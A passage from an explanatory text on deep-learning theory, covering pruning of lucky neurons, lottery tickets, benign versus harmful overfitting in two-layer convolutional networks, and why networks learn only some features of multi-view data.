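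Removing the others makes learning easier. The output is an average over the neurons, so pruning raises the share of lucky neurons in that average from 1/L to 1/((1 − β)L). The network classifies correctly when the lucky neurons' contribution outweighs the leftover pushes, which shrink like 1/√|D|. If the lucky share doubles, the network can tolerate leftovers twice as large, and it needs only a quarter as many labelled nodes. The theorem guarantees zero test error when |D| is at least of order

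(1 + L²σ² + 1/K) · (1 + r²) · (1 − β)² · L² / α²,

leaving out a logarithmic factor. The number of training steps it requires is proportional to (1 − β)·L/α. For ten patterns, the dependence on β works out as follows.

| Neurons removed | Lucky share of the survivors | Labelled nodes required | Steps required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 4% | 20% |
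| just under 90% | nearly 100% | about 1% | about 10% |

These numbers are sufficient, but a network might succeed with fewer. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the scaling on synthetic graphs with 10,000 nodes, counting a run as a success if it reached zero test error. The number of labelled nodes needed was almost proportional to (1 − β)² up to a limit, and the number of training steps fell almost linearly as they removed more neurons. Removing neurons at random made training slower than in the full network. Among 10,000 trained neurons from 100 runs, those with short weight vectors were the ones that pointed away from their class's pattern.

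The default settings of these experiments are far from satisfying the theorem's assumptions. They use 200 patterns in 50 dimensions, which cannot all be orthogonal, and a noise level of 0.2, while the theorem requires less than 0.005. The agreement therefore suggests that the mechanism still operates under some violations of the assumptions.

On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers and their citations, the full model had a test error of 30.4% with 120 labelled training nodes. With both neurons and graph edges pruned, the error was 28.7% with only 96. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic experiments because the difference is about 17 papers in a test set of 1,000, and it's unclear how much of it came from removing neurons rather than edges.

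### Small neurons that carry rare features

Magnitude pruning is safe in this model partly because p₊ and p₋ are equally common. When some features are much rarer than others, a neuron can have a short weight vector because its feature seldom appears. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for two versions of the same input and different outputs for unrelated inputs. Their network has one attention layer, which mixes information between the parts of an input, followed by one layer of m neurons. The data contain d features of unequal frequency. They call a neuron lucky if it ends up aligned with a single feature.

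The weight that a neuron puts on a feature scales with the feature's frequency, so a feature half as common as the most frequent one gets about half the weight. Neurons also mix more features when some features are rarer than others. The guaranteed number of lucky neurons per feature is of order m·d^(−ρ²), where ρ is the ratio between the highest and the lowest frequency, so the guarantee weakens quickly as frequencies diverge. With 100 features of equal frequency, it is one neuron in 100 per feature. If the most common feature is twice as common as the rarest, it is one in 100 million. These are lower bounds, so the true numbers may be much higher.

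Liao and colleagues also use magnitude pruning, but only as a temporary mask. At every step, they switch off the neurons with the shortest weight vectors while computing the network's outputs and loss, then update all neurons, including the masked ones. The masked neurons are mostly those that carry rare features, so the network does badly on inputs that contain those features, and the larger errors strengthen the gradient from those inputs. Liao and colleagues prove that the weight on the rare feature then no longer depends on how rare it is, and that at least of order m/d neurons specialise in it. The proof assumes that the mask covers only neurons specialised in the rare feature and that all other features are about equally strong.

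They tested the method on standard image collections with many images of some classes removed. They trained a network without labels, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs.

| Dataset | Largest class ÷ smallest class | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 79.3% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 75.6% | 83.6% |
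| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 74.2% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 47.1% | 54.9% |
| ImageNet | 256 | 63.2% | 65.1% |

The mask helps little on balanced data and much more on imbalanced data, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the accuracy gap between the most common and the rarest classes barely changed, from 5.7 to 5.6 points, so the gain did not come mainly from the rare classes. On CIFAR-100 with the same ratio, the gap shrank from 7.1 to 4.4 points.

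Deleting these small neurons for good would remove the rare features from the network. Neurons with short weight vectors are useless in the data of Zhang and colleagues, but in imbalanced data they can be the only ones that have learnt something uncommon.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

The cycle of training, pruning, returning to the starting weights and training again comes from Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They proposed that a large network contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights. They removed individual weights rather than whole neurons. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, tickets with 51.3% of the weights learnt faster than the full network, and tickets with 21.1% learnt faster still. The tickets kept the original accuracy until only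 2.9% of the weights were left. With new random starting weights, the same subnetworks learnt more slowly the more they were pruned, and their accuracy began to drop when 21.1% of the weights were left.

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, a neuron is lucky because of its starting weights, which may explain why the original weights matter. With ten patterns and 90% of the neurons removed, nearly all the survivors are lucky if they keep their starting weights, but only about one in ten would be with new random weights. In the synthetic experiments, pruned networks with new starting weights did train more slowly than the full network.

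The original version of the lottery ticket hypothesis does not hold up well in larger networks. According to *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* (2021), the first winning tickets appeared in small networks trained at low learning rates, such as 0.01. Other researchers found that at a learning rate of 0.1, a ticket with its original weights did no better than one with new random weights, and later work confirmed that deeper networks trained at high learning rates hardly show the effect. The usual remedy is to return the surviving weights to their values from early in training. According to *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023), this improves the tickets of complex networks when very few weights remain, though researchers do not fully understand why. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) objects that this remedy requires training the full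 network first, which departs from the original aim of training a sparse network from the start.

Shi and colleagues prove that, after one gradient step, a two-layer ReLU network contains a small subnetwork of neurons whose weights approximate the features that a good network needs. This subnetwork may not exist in the starting weights. Training it alone gives the same error guarantee as training the whole network, in a similar number of steps. Suppose that two features suffice, that a random neuron picks up a given feature with probability 0.01, and that the target error is 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem then requires about 16 million neurons, of which about 800 form the subnetwork. The theorem does not show that pruning by magnitude would find them.

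None of these theorems covers a network with several hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues pruned a 28-layer graph network on two datasets with more than 130,000 nodes each, and its test error fell. This result shows that pruning can help a deep network, but not that the surviving neurons were lucky in the theorem's sense. We can check that only when we know the relevant patterns.

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studies a small task in which a network has to detect whether all four inputs in any of several groups are on. In one run, the trained network was 97.8% accurate. Keeping only the largest quarter of the hidden layer's weights reduced accuracy to 72.5%. Returning those weights to their starting values raised it to 85.6% before any retraining, and retraining then brought it to 96.3%.

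The surviving weights tended to preserve places where a neuron's starting weights already resembled the pattern needed to detect a group. Training dropped some of these promising places, mostly in neurons that already served several groups, so competition within a neuron can also stop a good start from growing. After retraining, the detector for a group often sat in a different neuron than in the full network, whereas in the model of Zhang and colleagues a lucky neuron keeps its role throughout. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their conclusions to small networks that compute logical formulas and leave open whether those conclusions extend to larger networks.

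## When does the network learn the signal, and when does it memorise noise?

A filter can start with a strong response to a training example's noise instead of to the signal. Among 100 filters for a class, the strongest initial response to the signal is about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. For any one training example of that class, some filter's initial response to the example's noise is about as strong. Gradient descent amplifies both responses, and the network's accuracy on new data depends on which grows first.

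### How a filter memorises one example

Take a filter w for class j in the network of Cao and colleagues, and a training example of the same class whose noise patch is ξ. Write b for the filter's response to that noise, ⟨w, ξ⟩. The chain rule gives the push through the noise patch just as it did for the signal patch. The label and the sign j are equal, so they cancel, and one step adds

(η/(nm)) · g · σ′(b) · ξ

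to the weights. Early in training the loss derivative g is 1/2, and the slope σ′(b) is q·b^(q−1). The inner product of this update with ξ gives the increase in b per step:

ηq‖ξ‖²·b^(q−1)/(2nm).

The filter's overlap with the noise ξ follows the same growth equation as its alignment with the signal, but with a different constant. The signal's constant is ηq‖μ‖²/(4m). The noise constant has an extra n in the denominator because only one example contains ξ, whereas about half of the training set pushes the filter along μ.

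If the example belongs to the other class, the push has the opposite sign, so the filter's response to that noise shrinks until it reaches zero. The slope there is also zero, so the push stops. A filter therefore memorises only examples of its own class.

### Comparing the two take-off times

A quantity that starts at a₀ and grows at the rate c·a^(q−1) takes off at about 1/((q−2)·c·a₀^(q−2)). Dividing the take-off time for the noise by the take-off time for the signal gives

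(n/2) · (‖μ‖²/‖ξ‖²) · (a₀/b₀)^(q−2),

where a₀ and b₀ are the best filters' starting responses to the signal and to the noise. Both are about 2.5 of their own standard deviations, so the ratio a₀/b₀ is the SNR, and ‖μ‖²/‖ξ‖² is its square. The whole expression comes to n·SNR^q/2. If n·SNR^q is large, the signal takes off first, and if it is small, the noise does.

The starting scale σ₀ and the learning rate cancel out because they affect both times equally. The two cases below use 100 examples, 100 filters per class, q = 3, a signal of length 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and starting alignments with a standard deviation of 0.01.

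| | SNR 0.5 | SNR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the noise patch | 2 | 10 |
| Best starting response to the signal | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Best starting response to one noise vector | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| Steps until the signal takes off | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| Steps until the noise takes off | 330,000 | 2,700 |
| n·SNR³ | 12.5 | 0.1 |

With an SNR of 0.5, the network learns the signal even though the noise in each example is twice as long, because all 100 examples contain the signal. When the response to the signal starts growing rapidly, the best response to a typical noise vector has grown by only 19%. With an SNR of 0.1, the response to the noise starts growing rapidly before the best alignment with the signal has grown by more than about 5%. Once the network has fitted its examples either way, the loss derivatives fall and the slower pattern stops growing, as the runner-up filter does.

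The noise vectors take off at different times. The luckiest of the 10,000 pairs of an example and a filter of its class starts at about 3.9 standard deviations, while the best filter for the least lucky example starts at only about 1.7. With an SNR of 0.1, take-off so ranges from about 1,700 to 4,000 steps, still long before the signal takes off. Closer to the threshold, a network could therefore memorise a few examples before learning the signal from the rest.

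The exponent q determines how much a weak start disadvantages a pattern. At an SNR of 0.1, n·SNR^q reaches 1 with 1,000 examples when q = 3 and with 10,000 when q = 4. These thresholds ignore constants and logarithmic factors, which are large in the theorems.

### The signal-noise decomposition

To turn this comparison into a proof, Cao and colleagues write each filter as its starting weights plus a multiple of every vector that gradient descent can add:

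w(t) = w(0) + j·γ(t)·μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i ρ_i(t)·ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖².

The coefficient γ measures signal learning and exactly equals the increase in the filter's alignment with the signal. The coefficient ρ_i measures how far the filter has memorised example i. It only approximately equals the increase in the filter's response to ξ_i, because the noise vectors are not exactly orthogonal and growth along one slightly changes the response to another.

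The coefficients are easier to follow than the responses. Without mislabelled examples, γ never decreases, and neither does ρ_i for examples of the filter's own class. For examples of the other class, ρ_i never increases and stays close to zero. The response ⟨w, ξ_i⟩ can move in both directions because updates along the other noise vectors also change it.

Those disturbances are one reason the proof requires a high dimension d. A cosine of about 0.01 between two noise vectors is negligible for one pair, but the disturbances from 99 other examples could add up to nearly the size of a memorised response if they all had the same sign. To rule this out, the proof needs d to be at least 1024·log(4n²/δ)·α²·n², where δ is the allowed failure probability and α is four times the logarithm of the maximum number of steps. For 100 examples, a million steps and δ = 0.01, this is about 5 × 10¹¹. The m⁴n⁴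 requirement from the limits on the starting weights is even stronger.

The first stage of Cao and colleagues' proof covers the period when the loss derivatives are still large. They calculate a time by which the largest signal coefficient γ in each class must have reached 2, and a second time before which no noise coefficient can exceed half of σ₀σ_p√d. When n·SNR^q is large enough, the first time is at most half of the second. In the opposite case, they swap the roles of signal and noise, and show that every example has a filter with a noise coefficient of at least 2 while the largest alignment has at most doubled.

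The noise coefficients grow little, however low the target loss ε is, during the long second stage in which the training loss falls to ε. The loss derivatives drive the growth of these coefficients, and an example's loss derivative is never larger than its loss. The training losses summed over the whole stage stay below a limit that depends on ε only through logarithms.

### What the two theorems guarantee

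The theorems require small starting weights, a small learning rate, and numbers of examples and filters that each grow at least as fast as a power of log d. Each theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 1/d and describes the network at some step before a stated time limit.

| | Signal learning | Noise memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | n·SNR^q above a logarithmic factor | 1/(n·SNR^q) above a logarithmic factor |
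| Largest signal coefficient γ | At least a constant in each class | At most about σ₀‖μ‖ |
| Noise coefficients ρ | All at most about σ₀σ_p√d | At least a constant in some filter, for every example |
| Training loss | At most ε | At most ε |
| Test loss | At most 6ε + exp(−n²) | Of constant order, however small ε is |

Cao and colleagues call the first outcome benign overfitting and the second harmful overfitting. The training loss is the same in both, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Neither theorem covers the range between the two conditions.

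The logarithmic factors and constants are far from harmless. For q = 3, the proof of the first theorem asks n·SNR³ to exceed

C · 4096 · log(6/(σ₀‖μ‖)) · 4·log(8mn/δ),

where C is an unspecified constant. In the worked example with δ = 0.01, this is about 1.7 million even if C is 1. With 100 examples, the SNR would have to be above 25, not 0.5. The theorem establishes how the threshold scales with n and the SNR, and the growth equation gives a better idea of where it lies in practice.

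### Why signal learning gives a low test loss

In the signal-learning case, each filter is the sum of its starting weights, a multiple of μ and very small multiples of the training noise. A new example contains the same signal, so its signal patch produces a strong response in the right filters. Because the noise multiples are so small, a filter's weight vector, apart from the multiple of μ, still has a length of about σ₀√d, as it did at the start. The filter's response to the new example's noise patch is therefore Gaussian with a standard deviation of about σ₀σ_p√d, which is 0.02 in the example above with an SNR of 0.5.

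Cao and colleagues call a response to noise harmless if it is at most 1/2, which is 25 standard deviations away in this example. When all responses to noise are that small, the margin on a new example is within 1 of the margin on a well-fitted training example. The logistic loss falls roughly like exp(−margin), so lowering the margin by 1 multiplies the loss by about e. Converting between the exponential and the logistic loss adds another factor of 2, which gives 2e ≈ 5.4, and they round this up to 6.

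The term exp(−n²) covers the rare new examples whose noise produces a large response. The conditions on σ₀ keep the standard deviation of the response to new noise below about 1/n, so the probability that it exceeds 1/2 is of order exp(−n²) or less. With n = 100, this term is negligible.

A network that has memorised noise outputs values close to zero on new data. A filter that responds with 5 to the noise of one training example responds with only about 0.05 to fresh noise in 10,000 dimensions, and no filter responds much to the signal. The loss is therefore about 0.69, and the sign of the output depends on accidental overlaps.

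The second theorem bounds the test loss but not the test error, which is the share of new examples that the network misclassifies. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025), which compares ordinary gradient descent with a version designed to protect the privacy of the training data, partly fills this gap. It proves that, for a closely related network, the test loss of ordinary gradient descent stays at 0.1 or above at every step, even when the training loss converges. It also proves that the test error is at least a constant if σ₀ is small enough and training has run for long enough.

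Changing the training procedure can let the network learn the signal even at a low SNR. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses gradient descent with random errors added to the training labels. At first, the signal and noise coefficients both grow exponentially, and the memorised noise comes to dominate the output. The label errors then keep the noise coefficients oscillating within a constant range, because flipping an example's label reverses the direction in which that example changes them. The signal coefficients continue to grow until they are large enough to give a low test error.

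### Plain ReLU with wrong labels

In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) replace the polynomial activation with the plain ReLU, flip each label with a small probability p, and let the noise overlap with μ. Test labels are flipped at the same rate, so no classifier can have a test error below p. A network with almost zero training loss must have fitted the flipped labels too.

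Their theorem guarantees that gradient descent brings the training loss down to any chosen ε, in a number of steps of order mn/(ηεσ_p²d) up to logarithms. What happens on new data depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σ_p⁴d:

- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ_p⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ_p⁴d)).
- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ_p⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

Here C₁, C₂ and C₃ are absolute constants. Dividing by σ_p⁴d turns the threshold into a condition on n·d·SNR⁴, which depends on the dimension d separately from the SNR, whereas the threshold of Cao and colleagues depends on d only through the SNR.

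#### Why there is no race

Under the ReLU, a strong response grows no faster than a weak one. At the start, at least an eighth of the training examples belong to a given filter's class and have noise that activates it. Kou and colleagues prove that these examples keep activating the filter throughout training. Each step raises the filter's signal coefficient γ in proportion to ‖μ‖² and the sum of its positive noise coefficients in proportion to σ_p²d, the squared length of the noise. The ratio of γ to this sum therefore stays of order SNR² at every step and in every filter. They call this the time-invariant coefficient ratio.

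Learning the signal first does not stop the network from memorising the noise, or vice versa. At least 40% of the filters in an example's class respond to its noise at the start, and all of these go on to memorise it, whereas under the polynomial activation one or a few filters do most of the memorising.

The threshold follows from how much signal and noise each filter has accumulated by the end of training. Its n or so noise coefficients are of order 1, so its signal coefficient is about n·SNR². The noise part of its weights is a sum of about n nearly orthogonal vectors, each of length 1/(σ_p√d), so its response to fresh noise has a standard deviation of about √(n/d). The signal dominates the filter's response to new data if n·SNR² is well above √(n/d). Squaring the ratio of the two gives n·d·SNR⁴, the quantity in the theorem.

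With 100 examples, 10,000 dimensions and an SNR of 0.1, the signal coefficient is about 1 and the response to fresh noise is about 0.1, so the ReLU network should classify new examples well. With the cubic activation, the same data led to pure memorisation. At an SNR of 0.02, the signal coefficient falls to about 0.04 while the noise response stays at about 0.1, so the ReLU network fails too. These figures leave out constants, and the first case is at the edge of the theorem's conditions, which require n·SNR² to be well below 1.

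That requirement also means that most of the margin on each training example comes from memorised noise, whether or not the network generalises. In the signal-learning theorem for the polynomial activation, the network barely memorises anything. The ReLU result is a fuller case of benign overfitting, because the network memorises every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and still predicts new examples almost as well as possible.

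#### How the signal survives the wrong labels

A mislabelled example pushes each filter's alignment in the wrong direction. If 5% of labels are wrong, the correct examples outnumber the mislabelled ones by 19 to 1, which would be more than enough to outweigh them if every example had the same loss derivative. But the mislabelled examples might keep a much larger loss derivative, because the learnt signal favours the label opposite to the one they were given.

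Kou and colleagues rule this out by proving that the loss derivatives of any two examples stay within a constant factor of each other. An example whose margin falls behind has a larger loss derivative, so the network memorises its noise faster and the margin catches up. The theorem assumes that p is below a small constant, so that the correctly labelled examples outweigh the mislabelled ones.

They tested the result on 20 training examples with a flip probability of 0.1, using a network with 10 filters per class. They varied the dimension from 100 to 1,100 and the signal length from 1 to 11. For a signal of length 5 in 100 dimensions, the training loss went to zero and the test error reached the optimal value of 0.1. The gap between the largest and smallest margins stayed below 6 throughout. The theorem does not strictly apply to that run because the dimension is below n² = 400, so the agreement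 suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary.

### How much dimension does the theory need?

Kou and colleagues reduce the required dimension from about m⁴n⁴ to the larger of n² and n‖μ‖²/σ_p², up to constants and logarithms. For 100 examples and a width of 100, m⁴n⁴ is 10¹⁶, while n² is 10⁴. They also remove the upper limit on the width that the older condition implies.

Even n² is a very high dimension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so n² is 2.5 billion, about 800,000 times the actual dimension. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) explains that, for linear classifiers, the high dimension serves to make the noise vectors nearly orthogonal.

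*Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) requires d to grow only in proportion to n. Each input is a single vector of length about 1, and the signal makes up a share γ of its squared length (this γ is not the signal coefficient). Exactly k of the n training labels are wrong. The network uses the leaky ReLU activation, which has a small positive slope α for negative inputs, and is trained with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − margin) instead of the logistic loss.

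The proof bounds the length of the final weights instead of following individual noise coefficients. Gradient descent fits all the training examples in a finite number of steps, and the final weights are at most a constant times as long as the maximum-margin linear classifier, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A network with weights this short cannot rely much more on the noise than it must to fit the data. If γ is at least of order 1/k, overfitting is benign. If γ is at most of order 1/d, the test error is at least 1/8.

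When γ is 1/d, the signal's length does not exceed the typical size of the noise in any one direction. With 2,000 dimensions and 100 wrong labels, and ignoring constants, the harmful case begins when γ is below 0.0005 and the benign one when it is above 0.01. The theorems do not cover the values in between, a much wider gap than the one in Kou and colleagues' result. The theory also does not cover CIFAR-10, which has fewer dimensions than examples.

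Hashimoto (2025), in *Directional Convergence, Benign Overfitting of Gradient Descent*, extends the leaky ReLU results to inputs that are far from orthogonal because they share a strong signal. The input is yμ + z, where z is the noise. For Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction, the quantity that controls the test error is

n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d).

When n‖μ‖² is much smaller than d, this is about n‖μ‖⁴/d, the same expression as in the ReLU theorem of Kou and colleagues with σ_p = 1. When n‖μ‖² is much larger than d, it is about ‖μ‖², and more examples hardly reduce the error. Hashimoto proves matching upper and lower bounds, so the change between regimes is a property of the model and not a weakness of the proof. The results also cover noise with much heavier tails than a Gaussian.

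In this analysis, the random starting weights matter only through their size, which must be small compared with the first step. After that step, every neuron is active on all the training data, meaning that its slopes no longer change. All neurons with a positive output weight then converge to one direction, and all neurons with a negative output weight converge to another. A network of this kind has no lucky neurons, but it still has a threshold between benign and harmful overfitting.

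Hashimoto relaxes the orthogonality assumption more for the inputs than for the noise. When the noise has equal variance in every direction, the conditions still imply that d is at least of order n² in both regimes.

*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) keeps the input dimension fixed while the number of examples grows. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the training targets are bounded numbers, and a network of finite width learns by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. With a specially localised random initialisation, both the training error and the excess over the best possible test error go to zero. For some other methods in fixed dimension, the excess stays proportional to the noise in the targets. The result shows that benign overfitting does not require a high dimension, but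 it does not change the n·SNR^q threshold, because the data have no separate signal and noise patches.

### When memorised noise carries information

In all the patch models above, the noise has the same distribution in both classes, so memorising it can't help on new data. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) argues that this assumption makes the theory too pessimistic. Harmful overfitting is rare in large networks, and experiments suggest that memorising unusual examples improves accuracy when a data set contains many of them.

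They keep the two patches and the plain ReLU but give each class k its own noise, with a covariance set by a matrix A_k. A zebra's background is more often grassland than a ship's is, so the "noise" in a photograph of a zebra is some evidence for the label. For two classes with S_k and S_j training examples, they measure this evidence by the noise correlation ratio

(S_k · ‖A_kᵀA_k‖²) / (S_j · ‖A_kᵀA_j‖²),

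where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If the noise has the same distribution in both classes and the classes are equally large, the ratio is 1. Suppose instead that class 1 has noise with standard deviation 1 in the first half of the coordinates and 0.1 in the second half, and class 2 has the reverse. The ratio is then about 50.

The network still has a low error on all data when the signal is large enough. The condition for this reduces to that of Kou and colleagues when the noise is the same in every class. When the signal is weak but the noise correlation ratio is large, the network correctly classifies what Xu and Chen call long-tailed examples with high probability. The theorem guarantees a constant test error only when both the signal and the noise correlation ratio are small. The threshold of Kou and colleagues therefore overstates the risk of high test error when the noise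 differs between classes.

The guarantee for long-tailed examples uses a narrow definition of the term. An example counts as long-tailed if the trained filters of its own class respond unusually strongly to its noise. The guarantee does not cover atypical examples that produce a weak response, or ordinary data with a weak signal. It also requires the noise vectors to be nearly orthogonal, as in the older work.

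The ratio depends directly on class sizes. If class 2 in the example grows to ten times the size of class 1, the ratio for class 1 falls from about 50 to 5, because the noise memorised from the larger class dominates. Xu and Chen suggest this explains an earlier observation that discarding some of the majority group's training data can reduce the error on a minority group.

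## Why does one network learn only some of the useful features?

When the data contain a single useful feature, a network can only learn that feature or memorise noise. Most real classes have several, such as a car's wheels, headlights and windows. A network trained from one random start tends to learn only some of them, even when it has enough neurons for all.

### Two classes and four features

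Allen-Zhu and Li explain the effect with a thought experiment. Features v₁ and v₂ belong to class 1, and v₃ and v₄ belong to class 2. In each class, 80% of the examples are multi-view, meaning they contain both of the class's features at full strength. The rest are single-view, with 10% containing only one of the class's features and 10% containing only the other. For example, a photograph of a car from the front may be single-view because the wheels are hidden. Every example also contains one of the other class's features at a tenth of full strength, as when a car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes.

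Suppose there are 5,000 training examples of class 1. Of these, 4,000 contain both features, 500 contain only v₁ and 500 contain only v₂, so each feature appears in 4,500 examples. The random starting weights determine which feature the network learns first. If it is v₁, the network soon classifies all 4,500 examples that contain v₁ by a wide margin, and their loss derivatives fall close to zero. Only the 500 examples without v₁ still change the weights much, and the network fits them by memorising their noise.

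The same happens in class 2, so training accuracy reaches 100%. The memorised noise is useless on new data, and 10% of new examples lack the one feature the network learnt for their class. Test accuracy is therefore 90%, counting every such example as an error. With two classes, the network would get some of them right by chance, but with many classes it almost never would.

The 80/10/10 split is only an illustration. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses the same four features with a 60/20/20 split, and the same reasoning then gives a test accuracy of 80%.

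### The data model with many classes

The theorem of Allen-Zhu and Li covers k classes, where k is large. Each class has two features, and the 2k features are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. An example consists of k² patches, each a vector of d numbers, and the model generates it as follows:

1. Draw the label y, with all classes equally likely.
2. Include both features of class y, and include each feature of the other classes with probability s/k, where s is at most k^0.2.
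3. Place each included feature in a small, fixed number of patches, with the total strength given in the table below.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every patch, along with the faint traces of features described earlier.

| | Multi-view example | Single-view example |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the correct class | At least 1 each | At least 1 for one feature, about ρ for the other |
| Features of other classes | At most 0.4 each | At most Γ each |

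In a single-view example, each of the correct class's two features is equally likely to be the strong one. As the number of classes k grows, the strength ρ of the other feature shrinks like a small power of 1/k, and Γ shrinks more slowly, like a power of 1/log k. With 100 classes and s = 2.5, an example contains about five features of other classes on average.

A fraction μ of the examples are single-view, where μ in this section is a number, not the signal vector of the earlier sections. The training set has N = k^1.2/μ examples, so about k^1.2 of them are single-view. With k = 100 classes, that is about 250 examples, or two or three per class.

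The limit of 0.4 ensures that one feature is enough to classify multi-view data. Even if both features of a wrong class are present, their strengths add up to at most 0.8, which is less than the strength of a single feature of the correct class. One of a class's two features can be stronger than the other in every multi-view example.

The network has m neurons per class, with the smoothed ReLU described earlier. The score for a class is the sum of its neurons' responses over all patches. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability p. For each example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, which is close to 1 at the start. Gradient descent therefore pushes the correct class's neurons towards the features in the example. It also pushes the neurons of every other class away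 from those features, but at the start this push is only about 1/k as strong.

Two neurons per class, one pointing along each feature, would be enough to classify these data. The networks in the theorem have many more, so when a network learns only one feature per class, the cause is the training process, not a lack of capacity.

### Which feature wins

For class i, let Λ₁ be the largest starting alignment that any of the class's neurons has with the first feature, and let Λ₂ be the same for the second. Let S₁ and S₂ be the strengths of the two features. To calculate S₁, take each multi-view training example of the class, raise the feature's strength in each of its patches to the power q, add up the results, and average over the training set. The pair of class i and its first feature belongs to the lottery-winning set if

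Λ₁ ≥ Λ₂ · (S₂/S₁)^(1/(q−2)) · (1 + 1/log²m).

The condition for the second feature is the same with the indices swapped. Each condition compares the two features' take-off times, as in the earlier race between filters, and its last factor is a safety margin against near-ties. All the quantities come from the starting weights and the training data, so one could list the winners before training starts.

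Take the earlier example of a car whose best starting alignments are 2.7 standard deviations for the wheels and 2.3 for the headlights. With 100 neurons per class, the safety margin is 4.7%. If the two features are equally strong, the wheels win, because 2.7 is 17% more than 2.3, which exceeds the margin. If the headlights are 20% stronger in every patch and q = 4, their alignment counts as 2.3 × 1.44 ≈ 3.3, so the headlights win.

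A class can have at most one winner, and in a near-tie it has none. With 100 neurons per class and two equally strong features, about one class in six has a near-tie. This fraction falls roughly like 1/log m as the network gets wider, so nearly every class has a winner in the limit of the theorem.

The weaker feature can win because the largest of m random alignments varies from one start to the next. In the earlier example with q = 4 and one feature 10% stronger, the weaker feature wins in about 21% of random starts with 100 neurons per class, and in about 4% with 10,000. With more neurons, the largest alignment varies less relative to its size, so the difference in feature strength matters more. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weaker feature's chance of winning is at least an inverse power of m.

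Training a kernel classifier with a penalty on the size of its weights is a convex problem with only one solution. Every random start leads to that solution, so the random start could not have this effect there. Allen-Zhu and Li also contrast their result with earlier work on learning rates. In that work, one feature generalises, the other only helps the network to memorise, and the learning rate determines which one the network learns. In multi-view data both features generalise, and the random start determines which one the network learns.

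### Perfect training accuracy, predictable test error

Theorem 1 of Allen-Zhu and Li describes a single network trained in this way. It requires a large number of classes, a width m between a power of log k and k, and a small learning rate. After a number of steps that is polynomial in k, two statements hold with probability close to 1:

- The network classifies every training example correctly.
- Its error on new data is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ.

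Almost all of the test errors are on single-view examples. According to *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025), which builds on this theorem, the network classifies a new multi-view example correctly with probability close to 1, but its accuracy on new single-view examples is only about 50%.

When the network misclassifies a single-view example, it is responding to features of other classes rather than guessing. Suppose it has learnt wheels but not headlights for the class "car", and a new photograph shows the headlights clearly but hardly any of the wheels. The wheels appear with strength ρ, so the score for "car" is small but not zero. The photograph also contains features of several other classes, with strengths of up to Γ, and the network has learnt about half of them. When k is large enough, Γ is much greater than ρ, and a wrong class scores higher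 than "car".

The number of classes k that counts as "large enough" can be astronomically large. In the main text, Allen-Zhu and Li set ρ to k^(−0.01), which is 0.95 for 100 classes and falls to 0.5 only when k reaches about 10³⁰. The proof in their appendix also allows a smaller ρ, such as k^(−0.2), which is 0.4 for 100 classes. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism exists but does not predict the error rate for a data set of realistic size.

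The error rate is so consistent across networks because half of the single-view examples of every class contain the feature that the network has learnt, whichever one that is. A network that has learnt wheels fails on the cars without visible wheels, and a network that has learnt headlights fails on an equal number of different cars.

With many classes, the error rate varies little between training runs, even if the single-view examples are not split evenly between the two features. Suppose that in every class, three quarters of them show only the first feature and one quarter only the second, and that the network is equally likely to learn either. It then fails on either a quarter or three quarters of each class's single-view examples. Over 100 classes, the average error rate has a mean of 0.5μ and a standard deviation of 0.025μ.

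Real networks show a similar consistency. Allen-Zhu and Li trained six residual networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, ten times each, changing only the random seed. The 34-layer version, ResNet-34, averaged 71.66% test accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, and the other five varied less. All of them reached about 100% training accuracy. The similar test accuracies fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because networks that had all learnt the same features would also have similar accuracies.

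### Why the second feature never catches up

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the losing feature does not take off later, even though training continues long after the winning feature has taken off. If a class has a winner, every neuron's alignment with the other feature stays at about the starting scale σ₀, up to logarithmic factors, until the end of training. The estimates below also omit constants and logarithmic factors.

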